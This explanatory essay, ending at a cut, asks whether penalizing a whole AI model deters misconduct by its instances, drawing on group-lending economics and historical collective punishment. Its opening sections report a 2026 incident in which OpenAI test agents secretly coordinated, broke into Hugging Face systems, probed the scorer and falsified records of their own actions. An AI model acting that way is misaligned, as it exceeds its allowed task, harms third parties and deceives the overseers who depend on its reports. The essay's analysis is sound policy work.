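# Joint liability and collective punishment of AI models: does penalizing a whole model deter misconduct by its instances?

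## What does it mean to punish a whole model for what one instance did?

An AI company trains a model once, and thousands of copies of it may then work on different jobs at the same time. If one copy does harm, the sanctions that are easiest to impose (banning the model, slowing it down, retiring it early) fall on every copy. Among people, joint liability means that each member of a group answers for what any other member owes or does, and collective punishment means penalizing a whole group for the act of one or some of its members. Both have long histories, but the members of those groups were not copies of one another, and it is an open question whether the threat of losing a whole model would keep its copies from misbehaving.

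Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models with access to tools, so that they can act on a computer) got into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given the agents break-in exercises to test how well its models could find and use flaws in software. It meant to keep each agent apart from the rest, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automatic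 scorer worked, because many of them had exercises with no legitimate solution.

On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. Most of the agents ran on an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted this prototype and cut off research access to it. According to its later technical report, OpenAI had shut down the work running on the prototype's family of models and locked away their weights by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it on 25 July, and shut down one further version, found in the meantime, on 29 July.

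A second model took part and fared very differently. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The company released Sol broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), one day after the agents in the test had set up their message board. Sol appears to have remained publicly available throughout. OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) it offered paying users an updated Sol on 6 August. The outside investigators used Sol to read the evidence, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. They acknowledge that Sol could have given them a misleading account of what the agents, some of them copies of Sol, had done, and that they could not rule this out.

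OpenAI presented all this as incident response, and vengeance is an unlikely motive. But every copy of the prototype lost the chance to run because of what some copies did, which is what collective punishment of a model would consist of.

### One set of weights, many instances

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An instance is one running copy of the model, working on one conversation or task. A deployment is the product or workflow in which instances run, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. ChatGPT is one deployment of Sol, and the July test, which ran Sol without several of its usual safeguards, was another. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the business or person that puts it to use, such as an airline that runs its help desk on Sol. OpenAI was both in July, so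 it was easier than usual to say who should answer for the agents.

A developer can't penalize the particular instance that did the harm once its task is over, because the instance ends with the task. According to the reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the runs of all the central coordinators they had identified were over by the morning of 12 July, eight days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The weights remained, and every new instance starts from them. A developer that locks up the weights therefore stops every instance of the model, including future ones, as if a firm had dismissed its whole staff and stopped hiring because one clerk was dishonest.

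The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI's test launched across several models. But of 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. A few agents read the board and declined to help, but the high rate of joining suggests that many of the others stayed out only because they never came across the attack. Copies of one model share whatever dispositions training gave them, unlike villagers or fellow borrowers. This difference is the main reason to be careful with analogies from human groups.

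The deployment matters too, perhaps as much as the weights. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during the test can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. OpenAI made this measurement itself after the incident, and its technical report calls similar experiments preliminary. If the figure is roughly right, the fault lay in the combination of weights and deployment, and a penalty on the weights shuts down many deployments in which the model would hardly ever have misbehaved.

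Even "the model" can mean more than one set of weights. OpenAI's lockdown extended to derivatives of the prototype and other checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different points in training. Its August update changed the version of Sol used in ordinary chats but not the one used in its work and coding products, so one name covered two versions. A regulator that banned "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to specify which weights it meant, and a developer could respond by releasing a slightly retrained successor under a new name.

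Legal scholars have begun to work on this question. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask which AI committed an act, which is hard to answer when one agent may consist of many instances running on several models. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a stand of genetically identical aspen trunks that is one organism for some purposes, while for others each trunk is better treated as an individual. The right unit also varies with sanctions, since it makes sense to blame a single instance, but the thing someone can switch off afterwards is usually a deployment or a model.

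### Who can ban, throttle or retire a model

A ban stops everyone it covers from running the model, and a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it is a suspension. A throttle caps how much the model may do, such as how many requests it answers in an hour. Early retirement permanently withdraws the model before its developer would otherwise have replaced it. Each is a whole-model penalty if it applies to every instance because of what one or a few did. A scoped penalty applies only to the instance, deployment, tool or capability involved in the misconduct. How far a penalty extends depends on what the party imposing it controls.

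The developer holds the weights, so it can penalize a model more widely than anyone else can. Developers already retire models routinely. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it pulled GPT-4o, o3 and other models from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Enterprise and education customers could keep using them for 60 days, and other companies' software could still call them. The withdrawal wasn't a punishment, but a penalty would use the same controls, and the episode illustrates how selectively a developer can apply them. The one hard limit is that a developer cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights for download.

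A government has to work through the developer. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US House introduced a bill to make that possible, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the trigger would be an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill is a proposal and binds nobody. Governments also have informal means. Axios reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's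 request. Anthropic, a rival developer, had already had to pull back its Claude Fable 5 after the government stepped in, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

A platform that offers models from many developers can drop one from its catalogue, and a customer can stop using a model altogether. Either step affects every instance run through that platform or by that customer, but no others.

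### What the penalty is for

People may take a model offline for different purposes. Deterrence prevents misconduct by making the decision-maker expect to lose more than it would gain, so the decision-maker must know about the threat beforehand. Incapacitation removes the ability to offend, whatever the offender wants. Repair means finding and fixing the fault behind the misconduct. Public condemnation declares that the act was wrong, which may also give the victims some satisfaction.

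How long the model should stay offline depends on which of these aims the suspension serves. A suspension to stop harm can end when the danger has passed. A suspension for repair ends when a corrected version passes its tests, which might take an afternoon or might never happen. A deterrent suspension has to last as long as threatened, even if engineers fix the fault on the first day, because if it ends early, the next threat won't deter anyone.

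Locking up the prototype's weights incapacitated it, once OpenAI had found the stray version, but repaired nothing. OpenAI describes separate measures for repair: training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible, practice in distrusting unauthorized instructions from other agents, stricter isolation of tests, and automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. Most of these benefit other models. The lockdown also made diagnosis harder, because Wijk and colleagues could not question the prototype and had to work from its transcripts.

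The test did include a small deterrent threat, but it worked badly. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw in the target and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents discussed this rule at length and then looked for ways around it. At least 20% of those that the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. This may be partly because an agent with an impossible exercise would fail whether it was honest or the scorer caught it cheating, so cheating carried no additional penalty. Economists would say that marginal deterrence, the extra penalty for a further or more serious offense, was zero. A threat about a test score is very different from the loss of a whole model, so this is limited evidence about how agents would respond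 to the larger threat. But a penalty that an offender expects to suffer anyway gives it no reason to stop, and it may still have a reason to hide the evidence.

Condemnation is the aim of punishment that depends least on the target's own psychology. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether the public wants to punish AI systems and finds little such research. In the most direct studies it cites, by Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and expressly wanted to punish them, but doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deter the system from repeating its mistake. They expected it to help only as a form of correction, much like other feedback to a model. People reacted in a less considered way in an older experiment, where those who discovered that a computer program had cheated them over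 a shared sum gave up some of their own money so that the computer would get less. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues infer from such findings a possible "satisfaction gap", in which a court may fine the developer and leave victims feeling that nobody has dealt with the thing that hurt them. They offer this conjecture as a reason for research. Their evidence also has little to do with copies. In one study of accidents, researchers asked whether the engineer should be "punished" and the self-driving car "destroyed", and Ungless and colleagues remark that wrecking a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software does. Nobody seems to have asked people whether deleting every copy would feel different.

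The Hugging Face attack would be a fair test of these attitudes. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Whichever view the public takes, its wish to see a model punished is not evidence that the punishment prevents anything.

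### Whose conduct could change

The threat of a penalty can prevent misconduct only if it changes what somebody does, and there are three candidates. One is the instance itself, which would have to know about the penalty while deciding how to act. The prospect of losing the model would also have to influence its decision, even though its own run may end long before anyone imposes the penalty.

The developer is a more familiar target. It has revenue to lose, it chooses the training and the safeguards, and it will still exist when the penalty takes effect. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, who accept that punishing an AI system might deter others from building similar products but consider the drawbacks too great. They would rather designate a responsible person to face liability for the system's crimes. Customers and users are also harmed when a model goes offline,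 but most of them had no say in how it behaved.

That leaves the fellow instances, which took no part in the misconduct but would still lose the chance to run. A penalty could deter misconduct through them if they can see what other instances are doing and can stop or report it. Lenders rely on the same mechanism when they make a group of borrowers liable for one another's debts.

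## How does joint liability work in group lending, and does it raise repayment?

Poor borrowers have no assets to pledge as collateral, and the courts are often too weak to enforce repayment. Group lending replaces collateral with joint liability. A few neighbors form a group and each takes out her own loan, but if any one loan goes unpaid, the lender treats them all as in default. Nobody in the group can borrow again until somebody settles the debt. German credit cooperatives lent on similar terms in the nineteenth century, and the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh made the contract famous from the 1970s on. Members who have paid in full lose access to future loans along with the one who hasn't, so this penalty resembles a whole-model penalty more closely than a fine does.

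Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, attribute the appeal of joint liability to two advantages that neighbors have over a bank: they know more about one another's businesses, and they can punish a defaulter who has no money to lose. Economists have identified four ways this might help a lender. Borrowers can choose reliable partners, watch how those partners use the money, press them to repay, and cover their payments when they are unlucky. Watching and pressing resemble deterrence because they change how a borrower behaves, but choosing and covering can improve a lender's repayment figures even if every borrower behaves as she would have anyway.

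### Choosing, watching, pressing and covering

A bank often can't tell a safe borrower from a risky one, so it charges both the same interest rate, which may be high enough to drive the safe ones away. *Group lending, local information and peer selection* (Ghatak, 1999) showed that joint liability can bring them back if borrowers know which of them are safe. Suppose a safe borrower's business succeeds nine times in ten and a risky one's six times in ten, and a borrower who succeeds must pay 50 toward the debt of a partner who fails. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 13.5 on average (0.9 × 0.3 × 50). It saves a risky borrower only 9 (0.6 × 0.3 × 50), because she succeeds less often and so has to pay for a partner less often. A risky borrower therefore can't offer a safe one enough, in free labor for example, to make up for the added risk of being her partner.

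Safe borrowers therefore pair with each other, leaving risky borrowers to do the same. The same contract then costs safe borrowers less, because they seldom have to pay for a partner, and some who had stayed away come back. The bank's repayment rate rises because more of its clients are safe borrowers. In an earlier model by the economist Hal Varian, which Ghatak describes, the bank interviews one member of a group and rejects the whole group if she is a bad risk, which gives safe borrowers a reason to keep bad risks out.

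Once a borrower has the money, she may work less hard or take more risks than the bank would like. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, argued that a lender can reduce this danger by making neighbors, who are well placed to watch the borrower, pay a penalty if she goes bankrupt. He attributed much of Grameen's financial success to such peer monitoring. But he also pointed out that it moves risk from the bank to a cosigner who is less able to bear it.

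Ghatak and Guinnane prove that shared liability alone isn't enough to produce this effect, using a model in which a borrower's effort determines her chance of success. The following figures satisfy their equations. A successful project earns 180 and a failed one earns nothing, the effort needed for a probability *p* of success costs the borrower 100*p*², and the bank must collect an average of 40 per loan to break even. A borrower who is liable only for herself pays the bank 80 when she succeeds, and she works hard enough to succeed half the time.

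Joint liability adds a charge of 20 that a woman must pay if she succeeds and her partner fails. If each woman decides separately how hard to work, both still succeed only half the time. The charge falls only on a borrower who succeeds, so it discourages effort just as interest does. The bank can lower its basic charge from 80 to 70, but a successful borrower also expects to pay 10 on average to cover for her partner, so she still expects to pay 80. The success rate rises to two-thirds only if the women can agree on how hard to work and hold each other to it. If watching each other takes time and trouble, the arrangement can still work when that burden is small enough or when a woman who breaks the agreement has enough to fear from her neighbors.

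A borrower may also have the money and prefer to keep it. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral*, analyzed how joint liability affects her choice. If she defaults, her partners lose their credit too, which gives them a reason to be angry with her that they would not have if she had borrowed alone. Suppose she owes 120 and values future credit at 100. On her own, she would default. If her partners' anger means she would also lose help and goodwill worth 50, she stands to lose 150 by defaulting, so she repays. Economists call this stake in other people's good opinion social collateral.

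Finally, a business may fail through bad luck, and the partners may repay the loan for its owner. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* describes this as a form of risk sharing, which may lead people to borrow for projects they would otherwise think too risky. Joint liability can also save the bank the expense of checking borrowers' excuses. In Ghatak and Guinnane's model, partners who live close by can see whether a project really failed, and the bank has to investigate only when the whole group says it can't pay.

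Like other insurance, joint liability can make people careless. *Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) cites laboratory-style experiments by the economist Greg Fischer. Under joint liability, borrowers with limited information about each other took more risks because they expected their partners to bail them out. The problem eased when partners had to approve each other's projects in advance.

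### How one default becomes two

Besley and Coate also found that joint liability can make repayment worse. Suppose, leaving aside the neighbors' anger for now, that two women each owe 120 and value being able to borrow again at 150. If each is liable only for her own loan, each repays because 150 is more than 120. If one woman's business then fails, the bank still collects 120 from the other.

Under joint liability, the second woman would have to pay 240 instead of 120 to keep credit worth 150 to her, so she defaults too. The bank collects nothing and both women lose their credit, although only one of them was unable to pay.

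The outcome depends on how much the solvent partner values future credit. If it is worth 240 or more to her, she pays both debts, and the bank recovers 240 instead of the 120 it would have recovered under individual liability. If it is worth between 120 and 240, joint liability lowers repayment, because she would have repaid her own loan but won't pay 240 to keep her credit. Below 120, she wouldn't repay even her own loan. Ghatak and Guinnane's version of the model adds her income, since a given payment hurts less in a good year. She pays both debts after an excellent year but neither after a moderate one, when she would have repaid an individual loan.

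Both women may default even when both have the cash to repay. If each expects the other to keep her money, each faces a bill of 240 and defaults. They would both have repaid if each had expected the other to. Ghatak and Guinnane set this possibility aside by assuming the borrowers can coordinate, which is reasonable for neighbors who meet every week and less so for strangers.

A larger group spreads the cost of a default across more members, but defaults can still lead the others to stop paying. In a group of five, one default adds 30 to what each of the other four must pay to keep their credit, bringing it to 150, which is barely worth paying. After a second default, the remaining three would each have to pay 200, and all three would stop paying.

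A shared penalty can turn one default into several. When escaping the penalty would cost a member more than the penalty itself, the penalty no longer gives her a reason to repay her own share. Marginal deterrence was similarly zero for the agents in OpenAI's July test whose exercises had no legitimate solution. Pressure from neighbors can prevent some loan defaults by giving a woman who has the money another reason to pay, but it can't help when her business has failed and she doesn't have the money.

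### Removing group liability in the Philippines

By the 2000s many lenders were giving up strict group liability. Grameen itself began to let a borrower who had trouble repaying renegotiate her loan without involving her group. Comparing lenders is a poor way to judge whether this was wise, because lenders choose contracts to suit their clients and clients choose their lenders. Giné and Karlan (2009), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, avoided this problem with two randomized trials at the Green Bank of Caraga, a commercial bank in the Philippines.

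Green Bank lent to women with small businesses, starting with loans of roughly $18 to $90. Its clients belonged to village centers, which usually began with 15 to 30 members and met every week to make payments. Within a center, women formed groups of five and signed for one another's loans. If the five could not make up a missed payment, the whole center became liable for it.

The first trial covered all 169 centers on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank converted randomly chosen centers to individual liability in three waves of 11, 24 and 45. It kept the interest rate, repayment schedule and weekly meetings the same, but moved the members' collective savings into personal accounts. Nobody told the clients it was an experiment. The researchers typically saw groups clap when the bank announced the change.

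Default did not rise in the converted centers, which suggests that joint liability had not been keeping repayment up. The researchers followed the loans for almost three years, and their best estimate is that conversion made existing clients 1.1 percentage points less likely to be in default 30 days after their loans fell due. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.2, which rules out a large increase but not a small one. Conversion also made existing centers 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, gives this as a 37 percent reduction. Converted centers attracted more new clients, loans became smaller on average, and the bank's overall profitability did not change.

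The women in converted centers did monitor each other less. In a survey about a year into the trial, they were worse at naming who had missed payments and at predicting who would. They also became less likely to lend a fellow member money for an installment. Green Bank's clients had evidently been monitoring each other, but for most of them repayment didn't depend on it. The exception was women with weaker social ties, who had more trouble with default after conversion than similar women who remained under group liability.

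New clients in converted centers reported fewer difficulties making payments than new clients elsewhere. Giné and Karlan take this as a sign that reliable borrowers had been avoiding group liability because they expected to pay for others more often than others would pay for them. In Ghatak's model, joint liability attracts safe borrowers, so the evidence from Leyte counts against the model on this point.

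The trial removed less pressure to repay than its design might suggest. Women still paid in front of their neighbors, so a client who missed a payment risked her reputation with people from whom she might later want to borrow. The bank had also enforced joint liability loosely from the start, and was already giving new loans to clients in good standing while other members were in default. The trial therefore tested a mild form of joint liability, which had no measurable effect on repayment beyond the effects of paying in public and the promise of further loans.

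In the second trial, Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages where the bank had not lent before to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Clients knew the terms before they joined. The researchers again found no significant difference in repayment, but loan officers at individual-liability centers may have done work that members would otherwise have done unpaid. The officers spent about 90 minutes a week more on repayment work at each of these centers than at each group-liability center. The bank also opened centers in only 68 of the villages, partly because some officers did not want to lend without guarantors.

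### Evidence from India and Mongolia

The strongest evidence for group liability comes from a study of Saath, a non-profit that lends in the slums of Ahmedabad, India (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2012, *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*). From November 2007, Saath made only group loans, to groups of three to six people who had mostly chosen one another. Saath let existing individual loans finish, so clients switched at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had switched with those who had not yet. They analyzed 748 loans to 276 clients who borrowed under both systems. Under individual liability, these clients missed almost 20% of their monthly payments. The researchers' preferred estimate is that group liability lowered the chance of missing a payment by 11.2 percentage points.

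That is a large effect, but Saath changed other terms at the same time. It raised the interest rate from 18% to 24% a year, which should have made repayment harder, so Carpena and colleagues think they may have underestimated the benefit. The average loan also grew from about 10,000 rupees to 18,000, which may have made good standing with Saath more valuable. Almost 80% of the borrowers who finished an individual loan and could have taken a group loan did not, so the estimate describes people who were willing to be liable for others. It doesn't show what would happen if a lender imposed liability on everybody.

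Better repayment also does not necessarily mean better conduct. When a group member missed a payment, Saath's loan officer called the others together and collected the money from them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from partners paying for a borrower who was no more careful than before. The data do not separate this from peer pressure. However, all ten loan officers the researchers interviewed said that collection had become easier because clients were more disciplined about paying on time.

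Attanasio and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,148 women in 40 villages in rural Mongolia. XacBank, one of the country's main banks, offered group loans in 15 villages, individual loans in another 15, and no loans in the remaining 10. Neither kind of loan involved public repayment meetings, so embarrassment in front of a whole center can't have motivated repayment, though it may have in the Philippines. Repayment still did not differ significantly between group and individual loans.

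But XacBank took collateral for 91% of the individual loans, worth on average close to 90% of the loan, while the groups had to put up joint savings equal to only 20%. Group liability may have performed as well as individual liability because it substituted for collateral, as it is meant to. Or these women might have repaid under either contract.

The group loans did seem to affect how the women used the money. The likelihood of owning a business rose by 10 percent more in group-lending villages than in villages without loans, and households there ate better. Attanasio and colleagues found no significant such gains from individual loans. They suggest that partners discouraged one another from spending the money on other things, and note that women with access to group loans gave less to family and friends. *The Impacts of Microfinance* (2015), the published version of the study, reports no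 effect of group loans on household income.

Group liability improved repayment at only one of the three lenders, Saath. Saath's individual borrowers had to name two guarantors, but Saath hardly ever drew on the guarantors' savings, so the threat behind an individual loan was weak. Even without group liability, Green Bank had weekly public payments and very little default to begin with, and XacBank had collateral. The three cases differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the view that a shared penalty helps most where the lender has no credible penalty for the individual.

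### Four conditions for joint liability

Where joint liability has worked, or where economists can explain why it should, the members have usually met four conditions. It isn't safe to assume that instances of one model meet any of them. First, members choose one another. This lets borrowers use what they know about each other, and nobody has to answer for someone she would have refused as a partner. Ghatak cites a review by Huppi and Feder, who found that programs tended to do better when they lent to self-selected groups of people from the same village with similar economic standing.

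Members must also be able to observe one another well enough to tell bad luck from bad faith. Otherwise they can't pressure the right person, and each does best to choose her own effort and hope the others repay.

Monitoring helps little unless members can punish a partner who lets them down. Close ties give that partner more to lose, but they also make members reluctant to punish. After Green Bank dropped group liability, existing members were more likely to know the newcomers well. Giné and Karlan suggest that women were more willing to invite close friends and relatives once they no longer had to fear punishing them for a default. de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016) conclude from a formal model that explicit joint liability works best at intermediate levels of social capital, meaning the value people place on their ties to one another. Individual liability does better where ties are weak,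 and can also do better where they are very strong, because people then help each other repay without a contract requiring it.

Lastly, members must value what they stand to lose enough to pay a partner's debt as well as their own. In the two-borrower example, credit worth 150 was enough to make each woman repay her own debt but not to make her pay the other's as well. Lenders try to raise this value by promising larger loans to groups that repay, and XacBank also cut the interest rate and offered longer terms after each successful loan. A borrower who doesn't plan to borrow again has no such reason to repay, whatever the lender threatens to do to her group.

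## How did collective responsibility keep order in earlier societies?

Most collective responsibility in history was compulsory. A borrower chooses to join a lending group and can usually leave once she has repaid, but medieval English villagers and households in imperial China had to answer for their neighbors whether or not they trusted them. The rulers who imposed these rules had few officials and no police force, while an offender's neighbors often knew where he was and what he had done.

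In 2003, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson used this fact to explain collective penalties in general. He argued that an authority may punish a whole group without believing that its members share the guilt. It does so because they are well placed to identify and control the wrongdoer, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to act. In effect, the authority delegates its policing to the group. If Levinson is right, for this to work, members need as much knowledge of one another and power over one another as partners in a group loan have, and they must benefit more from acting than from keeping quiet.

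### Tithings in England, households in China

By the twelfth century, English kings required most males aged twelve and over to belong to a tithing, a group of about ten under a headman. In parts of the south and west, the whole village formed a single tithing. Clergy, lords and richer landholders were exempt from this system, called frankpledge. When someone accused a member of a crime, the others had to bring him to court. If he had fled, the court fined the tithing for failing to produce him, not for his crime, so the members could avoid the fine by catching him. Twice a year, the sheriff or a local lord checked that everyone required to belong to a tithing did so.

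Court rolls from the period record many fines on tithings whose members had fled. Suspects still ran despite the fines, though nobody can tell how many more would have run without them. The fines also raised money whether or not they improved policing, so the Crown had a reason to keep imposing them.

Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, describes a related English rule. When a robbery took place in a village, the residents had to raise a "hue and cry" after the thief and compensate the victim if they failed to identify him. Similarly, the much older Babylonian code of Hammurabi let a robbery victim who couldn't identify the robber claim compensation from the city where the robbery happened.

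China's baojia system relied more on informing. The Song dynasty minister Wang Anshi introduced it in the 1070s, starting with units of ten households. The Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1912, combined such units into groups of a hundred and then a thousand households, each with a headman, and told every household to post a list of its members at the door. Neighbors who knew of a serious crime were liable to punishment along with the offender unless they reported him.

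Baojia was supposed to cover almost everyone, but officials let the registers lapse, and emperors repeatedly had to order them to start again. The headmen were often people of low standing who could do little against a powerful family. Neighbors had a duty to inform on each other, but an informer still had to live beside the offender's relatives, who might frighten him more than a distant magistrate did.

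### Greek boards that shared a fine

Greek cities applied collective penalties to their officials. They preferred to give public business to boards rather than single men, partly because a whole board costs more to bribe. Rubinstein, in *Individual and Collective Liabilities of Boards of Officials*, studied inscriptions from cities other than Athens and found 96 clauses that appear to fine an entire board. Eighty of them penalize neglect of a duty, and 16 penalize a forbidden act. The failure they cover most often, in 29 clauses, is not collecting a fine or debt. Aristotle thought the office responsible for this kind of collection was the most difficult of all because it made the holder so many enemies.

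Blaming every member of a board for a neglected duty makes some sense, since any of them could have carried it out. A shared fine also gave each official a reason to check that a colleague who had taken on an unpleasant job did it. Suppose a collector took a bribe from a debtor and told his board that the man couldn't pay. If the city punished only proven bribe-takers, his colleagues would lose nothing by protecting him. Under a shared fine, they would all pay for the missing money unless one of them reported the bribe and shifted the blame to the collector. Rubinstein finds this tactic of blaming one man in an Athenian court speech, whose speaker expects members of the city's council to excuse their failure to build enough warships by saying that a treasurer had stolen the funds.

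Holding a whole board of officials liable helps only if an innocent member can clear himself. Historians generally think he could in Athens, because each member had a separate hearing when the city reviewed his conduct in office. The evidence for other cities is unclear because most of the inscriptions leave out the procedure, but Rubinstein thinks that some cities fined the whole board without a hearing unless a member objected. An official who expects to be fined whatever he says has a good reason to help hide the offense.

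Cities seem to have taken some account of how easily they could find the culprit. They often reserved individual penalties for offenses with an outside victim who could name the man responsible, such as a litigant whose case an official had blocked. By contrast, 56 of the 80 clauses about neglected duties involved neither an obvious victim nor a second board with a reason to complain, so detection depended on inspectors or on members informing against each other. This pattern fits Levinson's explanation well, but the inscriptions record only what cities threatened to do, and Rubinstein has to infer that the threats made officials more careful.

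Jones notes that several classicists have applied this kind of economic reasoning to Athenian officials. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, accepts it for the boards but argues that it explains only a small subset of the city's collective penalties. Most of them, she says, aimed to deter the offender directly rather than get other people to control him. Under Athenian law, for example, sons inherited their father's debts to the state and the loss of political rights that came with them. A small child can't monitor his father's finances, so if the threat worked, it was because the father cared what would happen to the child.

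Lanni's objection matters for AI because direct deterrence has different requirements. The offender must care about the other members of the group, but they need no information about him and no power over him. Instances that could neither see nor stop one another might therefore still respond to a whole-model penalty, if each cared whether the others kept running.

### How a town answered for its merchants

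In the Middle Ages a merchant from Pisa could borrow money in Florence, go home and never come back. Florence's court had no power in Pisa, and Pisa's court favored Pisans. Towns solved this problem with what Avner Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, calls the community responsibility system. The unpaid lender complained to his own town's court. If the court believed him, it seized the goods of any merchants from the borrower's town within reach and demanded compensation from that town. The merchants got their goods back if their town paid. If it refused, they lost the goods and trade between the two towns usually stopped for a while.

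The group consisted of the citizens of a self-governing town, who could not easily change towns to escape its debts. A newcomer to Venice had to pay taxes for at least ten years before becoming a citizen. Merchants abroad lodged together and had their own town's scribe write their contracts, so a lender who had never met a borrower could still find out where he came from.

In an example that fits Greif's model, a merchant borrows 100 at an interest charge of 10. He gains 30 from the trip if he repays and 120 if he doesn't. If he doesn't, his town pays 118 to settle the matter, which covers the 110 he owes and 8 for the complaint and the two courts' inquiries. The town then fines him 118, leaving him with 2 instead of 30. He therefore does better to repay even on the last trip of his life, when he no longer cares whether foreigners will lend to him again.

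His town must also find it worthwhile to punish him. Suppose 50 of its merchants each expect to gain 30 from one more trip. Sheltering the cheat would save the town 118 but put 1,500 at risk, so it pays and fines him. A town with only three such merchants would risk 90, so it would do better to let him keep the money. But if the foreign court has seized goods worth 25 from each of the three, the town has 165 to lose and pays. As trade grew, the threat to future business became enough by itself, which may be why seizures became milder. By the early fourteenth century, Florence normally gave foreign merchants a month to leave before it seized anything.

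Collective responsibility relied on both a town's power over its own people and its stake in future trade. The charters of Pontefract (1194) and Leeds (1208) required a defaulter to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods a foreign court had seized, or lose his property and be expelled. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor out of public funds and then demanded twice the amount from the debtor.

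Towns used collective liability only for obligations that a court could check, such as an unpaid loan. Greif found no evidence that they used it where one party had wide discretion, as when an agent traded on someone's behalf. Even over loans, courts disagreed. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa for money she said a Pisan's heirs owed her. Pisa denied the payment, and the court granted her request. In Greif's model, some retaliation of this kind is unavoidable even if nobody has cheated. If a town always paid on demand, the other side could invent claims, and if nobody ever retaliated, a town could deny every debt.

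Innocent people bore much of the burden. By 1155 even university students in Bologna, who had nothing to do with trade, were asking for immunity from the seizures.

Collective liability was widespread. Of the 44 Florentine commercial treaties that survive from before 1300, 33 regulate it. Two attempts to do without it suggest that it also helped trade. In the late thirteenth century the king of France put his own officials in charge of justice at the Champagne fairs, then the leading international market, but in 1326 a later king concluded that this had reduced trade and restored the old system. England abolished collective liability for debt in 1275, and a statute of 1283 acknowledged that merchants were becoming poor because they could not recover their loans quickly. These explanations come from the rulers themselves, and wars may also have hurt French trade, but this is still better evidence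 than any that survives for frankpledge or the Greek boards.

### A threat that produced no names

Authorities sometimes threaten a whole group to make its members identify an offender. On the night of 13 August 1906, gunmen fired into buildings in Brownsville, Texas, killing a bartender and wounding a police officer. Townspeople blamed Black soldiers of the 25th Infantry, who had recently arrived at the fort beside the town. The soldiers said they knew nothing about the shooting. The army's inspector general then warned them that they would all be discharged unless someone identified the gunmen.

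President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed 167 soldiers without a trial after none of them named a culprit. He took their silence as proof that they were protecting the guilty. The dismissal barred them from the army and from federal jobs and cost them their pensions.

The soldiers probably had no culprits to name. Their white officers had accounted for them soon after the shooting, and the case against them relied heavily on witnesses who had seen figures in the dark and on spent cartridges that someone could have planted. In 1972 the army cleared the soldiers and made their discharges honorable, but nearly all of them had died by then.

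A threat can only bring out information that someone in the group has. Roosevelt couldn't tell soldiers who knew nothing from soldiers who wouldn't talk, and the threat of dismissal didn't help him do so. If any of them was guilty, he had little reason to confess, since a murder charge was worse than dismissal.

Levinson's explanation also assumes that the authority wants to control crime and chooses whom to punish with that aim. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) find that self-interest and bigotry often motivate the people who impose collective sanctions. They argue that even people who want to deter wrongdoing tend to discount or ignore the harm to the group's members. Even before the shooting, white residents had opposed the posting of Black troops to Brownsville, so many residents may have welcomed the dismissals whether or not the soldiers were guilty.

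### Peace between groups

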